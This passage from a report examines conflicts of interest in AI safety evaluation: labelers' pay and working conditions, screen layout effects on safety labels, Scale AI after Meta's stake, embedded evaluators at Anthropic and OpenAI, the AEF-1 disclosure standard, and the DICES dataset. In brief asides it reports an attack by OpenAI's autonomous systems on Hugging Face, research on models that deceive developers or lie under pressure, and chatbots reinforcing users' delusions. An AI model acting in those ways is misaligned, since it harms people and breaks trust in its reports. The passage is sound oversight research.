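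Workers at other vendor firms had made similar complaints in 2023, when Google's chatbot was called Bard. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found workers had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Workers without specific expertise had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* identifies the firms as Appen and Accenture and reports that some workers earned as little as $14 an hour.

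GlobalLogic's raters also had little job security. The company laid off hundreds of them in early 2025. In September, AFP reports, almost 250 more lost their jobs after several had complained about differences in pay. That January, Ricardo Levario, a team leader, had helped send his colleagues a union survey about pay and conditions. About two weeks later, GlobalLogic restricted the use of its internal social channels, then fired him. The union called both actions illegal in a complaint to the US labor board (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). A Google spokesperson said that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

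These disputes concerned pay, workload and the right to organize. As at xAI, there is no public evidence that anyone lost a job because of a label they assigned, but a rater who had seen colleagues dismissed might well hesitate to criticize the guidelines.

### When one answer takes longer than another

Pay that depends on speed affects labels most directly when some answers take longer than others. Suppose a labeler earns 20 cents per chatbot reply. Marking a reply "safe" takes one minute, but marking it "unsafe" takes two, because the labeler must also choose a category and write a reason. The labeler then earns $12 an hour for "safe" labels and $6 for "unsafe" ones. Even a labeler with no stake in the developer's success therefore has an incentive to choose the label that makes its model look better. A strict deadline could have the same effect on someone paid by the hour. The incentive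 would be reversed if labelers had to give reasons only when they marked a reply "safe".

Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* summarizes more than a decade of studies showing that people sometimes answer surveys in whatever way saves time. In one, Eckman and her colleagues checked survey answers against administrative records and found that people learned to say "no" when each "yes" immediately led to more questions. In another, she estimated that households in the first round of a US spending survey underreported their purchases by about 5 percentage points. But the answers of people who stayed in that survey tended to improve over time.

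Crowd workers may be less prone to giving false answers to shorten a task than their pay would suggest. In *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues randomly gave 405 people one of two versions of a survey. In one version, follow-up questions came immediately after each "yes", so participants could learn to avoid them. In the other, the follow-ups came only after all the opening questions. Participants facing immediate follow-ups said "no" to an average of 2.5 of 6 questions about clothing purchases, compared with 2.2 in the other group. For household goods, the averages were 1.2 with immediate follow-ups and 1.3 without, and the overall difference between the versions was not statistically significant. The crowd workers also took fewer shortcuts than members of an ordinary online survey panel. However, the participants were answering questions about their own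 lives, and may behave differently when labeling someone else's words.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 crowd workers on a task closer to labeling. The workers saw ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and judged whether the figure was right. Half of them, chosen at random, had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. As expected, this group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. It also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

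Steady accuracy is less reassuring for a safety evaluation, which depends on the number of failures found. Suppose an automated grader suggests "safe" for every reply, and labelers who disagree must write an explanation. If the extra work leads them to miss five real failures and also prevents five false alarms, their accuracy will not change, but they will report ten fewer failures.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best. Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the labeling rules, and extra money cannot help people apply rules they do not understand.

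### The effect of screen design

Screen layout can also change labels, even when workers' pay does not depend on their answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 US crowd workers to one of five layouts. All workers received an hourly wage and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Each group labeled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labeling each tweet.

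| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Both questions on one screen** | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| **Two screens per tweet, hate speech first** | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| **Two screens per tweet, offensive language first** | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| **All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language** | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| **All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech** | 31.8% | 59.0% |

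The share of hate speech labels was a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first. If layout has a similar effect on labels for chatbot replies, a developer could lower its reported rate of hateful replies by putting more questions on one screen, without changing the model, the guidelines or the labelers.

Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it requires the fewest clicks. Some workers may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied. Others may have focused on the difference between "hateful" and "offensive" and so applied each label more narrowly. The experiment could not separate these explanations, and it did not establish which layout gave the most accurate labels.

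Question order also affected labels in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Workers labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that workers became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on, and that they judged a tweet less hateful if they had just read a worse one. Sama's teams read about violence and abuse all day, so a similar effect could have made moderately harmful passages seem mild to them. Randomizing the order of items would spread such effects across the data, but labelers would still get tired.

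### Matching the expected answer

Vendor firms have good reason to check their workers' labels. Beck cites an experiment in which people knowingly gave wrong answers for more money, but did so less when they sensed they might be caught. Firms usually check by comparing some of a worker's labels with gold labels or a reviewer's judgment.

An accuracy score based on gold labels also measures conformity. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate, but does not explain how the company calculated accuracy. If it used gold labels and 5% of them were wrong, a moderator who labeled every item correctly would score 95% and miss the target, while one who matched the gold labels, errors included, would score 100%. Someone who disagreed with the guidelines on more than 3 items in 100 would have to set that disagreement aside to keep the job. When unsafe items are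 rare, a moderator can also meet the target by labeling everything safe without checking.

A moderator can also miss the target by chance. If a company scores 50 items at a time, a moderator whose long-run accuracy is exactly 97% will do so about 44% of the time. Asking a colleague about a difficult item might help, but according to Fraizer, GlobalLogic had forbidden moderators to ask one another too many questions. That rule could make their first labels more independent, as NVIDIA's separate labeling did, but NVIDIA's annotators also had regular group training and written explanations of their mistakes.

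*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which outside workers earned a fee for each practice conversation they wrote for a chatbot, while in-house workers earned an hourly wage and did most of the reviewing. The researchers acknowledge that the in-house reviewers may have preferred their own conversations. An automated check had also found fault with 74% of the outsiders' conversations that the in-house reviewers rejected, which suggests that most rejections had some basis, but the other 26% depended on the reviewer's judgment alone. The study was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot separate the effect of pay from differences in skill or training.

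For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), the sociologist Milagros Miceli and two colleagues spent several weeks at image-labeling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. They found that managers passed clients' categories down to labelers, who mostly treated the categories as a technical matter rather than as one possible view of the world. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada examined 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, mainly from Argentina and Venezuela. They concluded that insecure work and dependence on the income made labelers obey instructions, and that performance scores further limited their room to disagree.

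Obedience can help when a client wants a written rule applied consistently. But when the rule is wrong or incomplete, labelers are often the first to notice because they read the material. Miceli's interviews and observations convincingly explain why labelers might not mention the problem, but they do not measure how many labels would have been different if the workers had felt secure.

### Are contractors more independent than employees?

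Contractors have some advantages over a developer's employees as labelers. A Sama labeler would have gained nothing from a rise in OpenAI's value and had no colleagues there waiting to launch a model. Contractors may not know which company's model wrote a reply or what their label is for, which is a form of blinding. Their conflict of interest is therefore milder than that of an executive with equity, who also has far more discretion.

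An employee with valuable shares and other job offers can often risk annoying a manager, but a contractor who needs next week's wages may not be able to. Sawyer told Fraizer that colleagues learned they had been laid off when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. Vendors also depend on developers through contracts and sometimes ownership. Fraizer notes that Google could cancel its contract with GlobalLogic even if the raters there won a union contract.

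This dependence can favor strict labels as well as lenient ones. OpenAI wanted Sama's workers to recognize harmful text so that its filter would work, and it would have been displeased if they had overlooked abuse. A developer measuring its own model before a launch may have more reason to welcome a low failure rate. In both cases, the contractor is safest giving the label the client seems to want. Equity is therefore fairly unlikely to bias contract labels, but any bias in the client's instructions could easily affect them.

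A vendor can also refuse a client, as Sama did when it gave up all its work for OpenAI. Its managers made that decision, but much of the harm fell on the labelers. Contract workers can sometimes win better terms. In December 2024, support staff who worked on Google Help for Accenture reached a union agreement with protections on remote work and workplace surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024).

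Confidentiality terms make labelers' accounts harder to check. Vendor firms commonly require workers to keep clients' names, guidelines and data secret. Some secrecy is necessary, but a labeler who believes that a rule hides real harm usually cannot show an outsider the rule or the replies in question. OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing firms it used, and Perrigo's four sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Other terms limit workers' legal options. According to a 2024 Intercept Brasil report cited by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, one platform Google used required workers to waive their right to collective legal action.

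The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli leads, tries to fill part of this gap by having labelers and content moderators investigate their own workplaces. Since 2024, workers from countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany have published reports, films and other accounts of their jobs. They can describe practices that a visiting researcher might never see and a vendor would not advertise. The participants are not a random sample, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to take part, so their accounts cannot show how common a practice is. The union survey that Levario helped distribute at GlobalLogic went to all 1,800 of his colleagues and could have given a better estimate, but it covered pay and working conditions. Researchers could use a similar survey to ask workers how often they had given a label they believed was wrong because they expected a reviewer to want it.

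## Outside firms with ties to developers: Scale AI and the independent evaluators

Data-labeling vendors sometimes grade models that their own labels helped train. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, built its business on selling human-labeled data to most of the leading developers, and it also published rankings of their models. In June 2025, Meta, one of those developers, bought just under half of the company. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR don't sell labels, but they need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased models. In 2026, some of their staff began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

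### Scale AI before and after the Meta deal

Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023), the announcement of its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, called the company the "leading test and evaluation partner" for frontier AI developers. Developers usually wrote their own safety guidelines, and many hired Scale's experts to apply them. Scale said that results were inconsistent because each company's rules differed slightly, and that rules written without outside advice could overlook important harms. The lab would therefore build standard tests for the whole industry. This was a sensible aim, but Scale also promised to keep offering customized evaluations, so it would be comparing companies that were paying it for other work.

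The lab published its leaderboards in May 2024. Scale kept the prompts private so that developers could not train on them, and had its own experts judge many of the replies. It also worked with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on safety benchmarks including WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside company to test models on its behalf.

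Four months later, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new AI lab but kept his seat on Scale's board. Summer Yue, the first director of Scale's evaluation lab, also moved to Meta. The companies said they would do substantially more business together. Meta could not use shareholder votes to direct Scale, but it was now Scale's largest outside owner and a growing customer, so Scale's managers had good reason to maintain good relations with it.

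Other customers soon pulled back. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with the company in 2025 and was now talking to Scale's competitors. Reuters' sources said Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was winding down its work with Scale, but said it had begun before the deal because it needed more specialized data. The customers reportedly worried about secrecy, because the labels a developer orders reveal what it is trying to teach its next model. Scale said it would continue to protect customers' data. The reports mentioned no complaints that the leaderboards favored Meta.

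Scale kept publishing leaderboards after the deal and added new ones, including a programming test called SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. But the deal had changed its conflict of interest. When Scale sold labels to Google, OpenAI and Meta, a ranking that pleased one customer would disappoint another, so its commercial interests partly canceled out. Afterward, Meta's interest outweighed the others. That is a reason to watch the rankings more closely, though there is no public evidence that the sale affected them. Outsiders could look for favoritism by checking whether Meta's models began to do better on Scale's leaderboards than on other organizations' tests of the same skills. They could not rescore the replies themselves, because Scale keeps the prompts secret to protect them from developers.

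### Can a data seller grade its buyers fairly?

Bansal and Maini warned about this dual role in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2024), before the Meta deal, and published the argument again in 2025 through ICLR, a machine learning conference. They argue in part that a company that sells a developer training data and then tests the resulting model has an incentive to design tests that show off its client's strengths. They suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers, and that companies separate their data and evaluation divisions, as financial firms must separate some of theirs.

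They also argue that the results can be biased even if everyone is honest. The people who write a model's training examples have habits, such as a preference for short answers or numbered steps, and the model learns these habits from the examples. If the same people later compare the model with a competitor, they may prefer the model's replies because those resemble their own.

For a simulation, Bansal and Maini used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two vendors' labelers. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's, then had both new models reply to 805 test prompts. GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better reply to almost every prompt:

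| | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o as judge** | 407 | 396 |
| **Claude as judge** | 314 | 489 |

Each judge favored the model trained on its own answers more than the other judge did. The difference was large enough to change the ranking. The two models were nearly even by GPT-4o's judgments, but model B clearly won by Claude's.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* reports a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggests that the difference may reflect how the two judges work. But both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes (407 − 314 and 489 − 396), divided by different totals. The judges disagreed in the predicted direction, but the experiment cannot show which of them was biased. Nearly all the bias was Claude's if impartial readers would have preferred the two models equally often, but all of it was GPT-4o's if they would have preferred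 model B 61% of the time.

A vendor's human labelers would probably show a weaker effect. Each simulated vendor had a single judge, while a real vendor has hundreds of labelers whose personal tastes partly cancel out. Habits from the vendor's training and guidelines would not cancel out, because all its labelers share them. The simulation also measured general preferences, which leave more room for taste than detailed rules about harm do. Llama Guard's advantage on labels from Meta's own red team shows that something similar can happen with human safety labels, though differences between the companies' policies may explain much of that advantage.

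Maini was also affiliated with DatologyAI, which prepares training data for AI developers, when he wrote the post. He disclosed this commercial connection to the market he was criticizing.

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. It is not a safety test, but it is a clear example of undisclosed sponsorship. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, though it had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was holding some back as a check. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch replied that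 its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But when readers in December first heard about the benchmark, they could not have taken the sponsor's access to the problems into account, because nobody had told them about it.

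### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to its systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his promise after details were released about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers also signed a White House AI accord that commits companies to working with independent evaluators.

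Anthropic began with METR. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). In November, OpenAI started a pilot program with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes models' internal workings).

The nonprofits mostly refuse cash from developers but accept other kinds of help. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for their models). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment for it and used the free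 tokens mostly for data analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI covers computing costs and lends devices and desks but pays no fee.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this test. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, is harder to judge. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to sell Claude-based services to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it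 earns more when its clients trust Claude. A firm can therefore pass a test of dependence and still have a substantial interest in the result.

OpenAI relies more on screening. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. A company has to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could also use that power to keep out a harsh critic, and the public would probably never find out.

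**Who controls publication.** Anthropic's terms changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked under an older agreement, which allowed Anthropic to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero, but it can still redact. The agreements differ in what a company can remove and what the evaluator can say about it:

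| | What the company may do | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's report** | Veto publication or redact any part | Published a statement that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| **METR's November 2026 assessment at Anthropic** | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
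| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Request redaction of non-public information; bar publication of results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

A company's veto over reviews can distort the public record without readers knowing. If evaluators write ten reviews, four of them unfavorable, and the company blocks two of those four, the public sees eight reviews, of which 25% are unfavorable instead of 40%. There is no sign that Anthropic ever did this, but someone who read only the published reviews could not have ruled it out.

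Readers can notice a redaction more easily if the evaluator is allowed to mention it. METR published its redacted November assessment with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew what kinds of evidence were missing, but not what that evidence showed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. She considers talk of "auditing" AI companies premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could check.

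OpenAI's terms also restrict what evaluators can learn from employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of its agreement, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR adds that OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thought managers had pushed for a convenient safety label would therefore have trouble telling Apollo in private.

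Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to others, that the industry had no standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-level". Its six-week pilot includes at least one internal-only model, but the public will see only results on released models. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management.

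The evaluators have some useful powers. METR can set its own priorities for studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within agreed limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report which requests for more access OpenAI granted or refused. For example, if OpenAI refuses a request to see the labels behind a favorable score, readers will know that Transluce could not check them.

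### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw. METR refuses cash but accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also works with Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

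Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to Anthropic's investors. METR received $10 million from a program at RAND, a research institute. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. The investors had no obvious way to direct METR's findings through this chain, but METR's staff may know where the money came from, which could create a conflict of interest even if nobody gave them orders.

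METR's reviews of the February and August risk reports both challenged parts of Anthropic's account, which counts against the strongest form of this criticism. It is hard to know whether METR softened anything to keep its access, because an evaluator's private decisions about wording leave no public record. The objection about staff numbers holds however honest METR's staff are, because a small team can examine only a few of the thousands of judgments behind a developer's safety results.

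### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to set common rules in AEF-1. Staff of organizations that do these evaluations, including METR, helped write it (METR, 2025). They have the expertise, but also an interest in rules they can meet themselves. AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and ends with a checklist for evaluators to publish with their results. Transluce has promised to use it for the OpenAI pilot.

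AEF-1 requires that the developer not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For other ties, it mostly relies on disclosure. Evaluators must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. They must also disclose any equity a competitor holds in their organization, and the rules on personal shareholdings extend to some close family members. A general duty to disclose anything relevant covers conflicts that the checklist does not mention.

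Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the AI industry's influence on science, published the critique *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* on December 3, 2026. Bak-Coleman objects first that the employment question covers only the present. Someone who left a developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or is considering its job offer could truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the past few years as well; *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

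Bak-Coleman gives three examples. In the most serious, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic during the November assessment, while METR's checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, because the evaluator did not work for Anthropic. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own list of disclosures, so the example shows a gap in the checklist more than concealment by METR. The gap still matters, because a possible salary and shares in a company about to go public are a strong financial interest. METR could have removed this conflict by taking the evaluator off the assessment.

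Another example is Luke Hewitt, a coauthor of Transluce's study of chatbots and mental health, who had previously consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, a model the study tested. It published that report in August 2024, two years before the study, so the work would fall within the *PNAS* period. Hewitt mentions the consulting on his website. The result does not appear to favor OpenAI, because GPT-4o was among the models that most often reinforced users' delusions.

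The remaining example is Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR. He contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his OpenAI job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Readers need to know about a recent job because it could bias a judgment in either direction. A former employee may still hold shares or have friends at the company, but may also be unusually critical of it. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Cunningham told colleagues when he left that OpenAI's economic research was in danger of becoming advocacy.

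Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators, whose investors included Anthropic when it raised money in April 2025. He acknowledges that neither company's announcements suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American cardiology associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may speak but not vote.

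Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI may matter more. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

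Family, friends and donors raise similar problems. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gave his shares in a developer to his sister and whose father, an investor in that developer, funds his organization. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these ties, although the general duty to disclose conflicts should. That duty is weaker than a direct question because the evaluator must first recognize the conflict.

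His criticism about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the developer, and disclosure cannot remove it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next time. The same pressure can also favor honesty, because an evaluator known to be lenient would soon lose credibility, and its approval would then be of little use to the developer.

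People involved in the Forum's project responded to an earlier post by Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, and he wrote the second post about it. Some members' own policies are stricter than the checklist. METR, for example, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, while Transluce accepts them. Both could satisfy the same standard, so a reader needs the details as well as the completed checklist.

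AEF-1 has a practical reason for relying on disclosure. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a four-year ban on former employees could exclude much of the expertise. But this argument does not apply to barring job negotiations, which a person can postpone for a few weeks, or to asking about employment in the past few years, which excludes nobody.

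### Who else could pay?

One way to reduce the pressure on evaluators is to stop developers from choosing and paying them. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for each assessment, and a harsh report lowers its chance of another contract with the same developer from 80% to 40%. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. If all developers paid into a common fund, and an independent administrator assigned evaluators at random, a harsh report would cost the evaluator nothing. Researchers have tested a version of this idea with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

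*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, applied lessons from other kinds of auditing to AI and recommended, among other measures, a national board to oversee auditors. A board could accredit auditors and punish dishonest ones even if developers kept paying the fees. That would protect against flagrant misconduct but do less about mild leniency in close calls, which is hard to prove. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove part of the reason for leniency.

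Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a common fund, the AI Safety Fund, which they started in 2023 with several philanthropists. It has given grants for safety research, including work on better tests, but it does not assign evaluators to particular models. An outside institute ran it at first, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, later took over. A fund for assessing the companies' own models would need a more independent administrator, because the companies, though competitors, would all benefit from a lenient evaluator.

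Charitable donations are the main alternative in use. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled charitable funds, which combine many donors' money and decide where it goes. No single donor to such a fund can easily punish METR for a particular report. But wealth from AI companies could become a large source of charitable money for AI safety, particularly if Anthropic's founders keep their pledges to donate most of their equity. METR could refuse a founder's donation under its current rule, but it would also have to decide whether to accept money from a foundation that the founder had endowed.

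Governments can also employ evaluators directly, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute. These evaluators do not need fees or donations from developers, but their government may want the domestic AI industry to grow, and the institute has relied on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

None of these funding sources would solve the problem of access by itself. METR and Transluce already take no fees from the companies they assess, so a common fund would not remove the main pressure on them, which is that a developer that controls access can punish a harsh report by shutting them out. An administrator would therefore need the power to decide which evaluators get access as well as which get paid, and developers would have to accept those decisions by contract or by law.

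The European Union has taken a step toward requiring access for outside evaluators. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must be able to protect confidential information.

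After release, signatories must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. A similar exception applies to models comparable to safe ones. Signatories must promise not to sue evaluators who follow the agreed rules. When a company reports to the European AI Office, it must include any available reports by its outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why.

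A veto like the one in Anthropic's older agreement with METR would be hard to reconcile with that last rule about publication, though developers could still redact confidential information. The code does not create a common fund or have the AI Office assign evaluators. The developer still chooses who tests its model before release, and a company that wanted a sympathetic evaluator could look for one among those that qualify.

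## The DICES dataset: how labelers' backgrounds change safety labels

Evaluators' age, education and experiences can affect their safety labels, even when they have never taken money from a developer and nobody has a stake in the result. To study these differences, researchers at Google and two British universities built a dataset called DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). It records who gave each label, which has allowed other researchers to reanalyze the data and argue about what it means.

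### What DICES contains

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation had at most five turns, and labelers judged only the chatbot's last reply.

| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations** | 990 | 350 |
| **Labelers** | 173, in the United States and India | 123, all in the United States |
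| **Labelers removed for poor work** | 13 | 19 |
| **Labelers per conversation** | 60 to 70 | 123 (104 after removals) |
| **Safety questions** | 24 | 16 |
| **Expert gold label for every conversation** | No | Yes |

Most labeling projects collect three to five labels per item. In the smaller set, each of the 104 labelers left after the removals read all 350 conversations, so no group could look strict just because it was given worse ones. The labelers were 57 women and 47 men. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z, the youngest of three age groups.

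Labelers first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any of these made the labeler's overall label "unsafe", so promoting a brand counted as much as making a threat. In the smaller set, 33% of the labels were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

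### Google's experts were stricter than the crowd

The gold labels came from Google's own trust and safety experts, who write labeling guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labeled each conversation and a pool of five verified the label. Verification can catch mistakes, but it does not show how often the experts would have agreed if they had labeled the conversations separately.

The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The chatbot's failure rate would therefore be 26 percentage points higher if it were based on the experts' labels instead of the crowd's majority.

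Employees who wanted their company's chatbot to look safe should have produced the opposite pattern. This is some of the best available evidence that in-house labelers are not always lenient, though it comes from a research project rather than a product release decision. The experts also knew the policies better than the crowd did, and their job was to find violations. Majority voting accounts for part of the gap, since a reply that 45% of the crowd called unsafe still counts as "safe". Aroyo and colleagues do not settle which side was right, and there is no outside standard for deciding.

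### Separating groups from individuals

Comparing group averages can mislead. If three members of a ten-person group mark almost everything unsafe, the group will have a high average rate of unsafe labels even if the other seven label typically. One person's labels also resemble each other, so 350 labels from each of 23 people are closer to 23 independent opinions than to 8,050.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, dealt with this by fitting a multilevel model to 101,286 overall judgments from 252 DICES labelers. In simplified form, the model is

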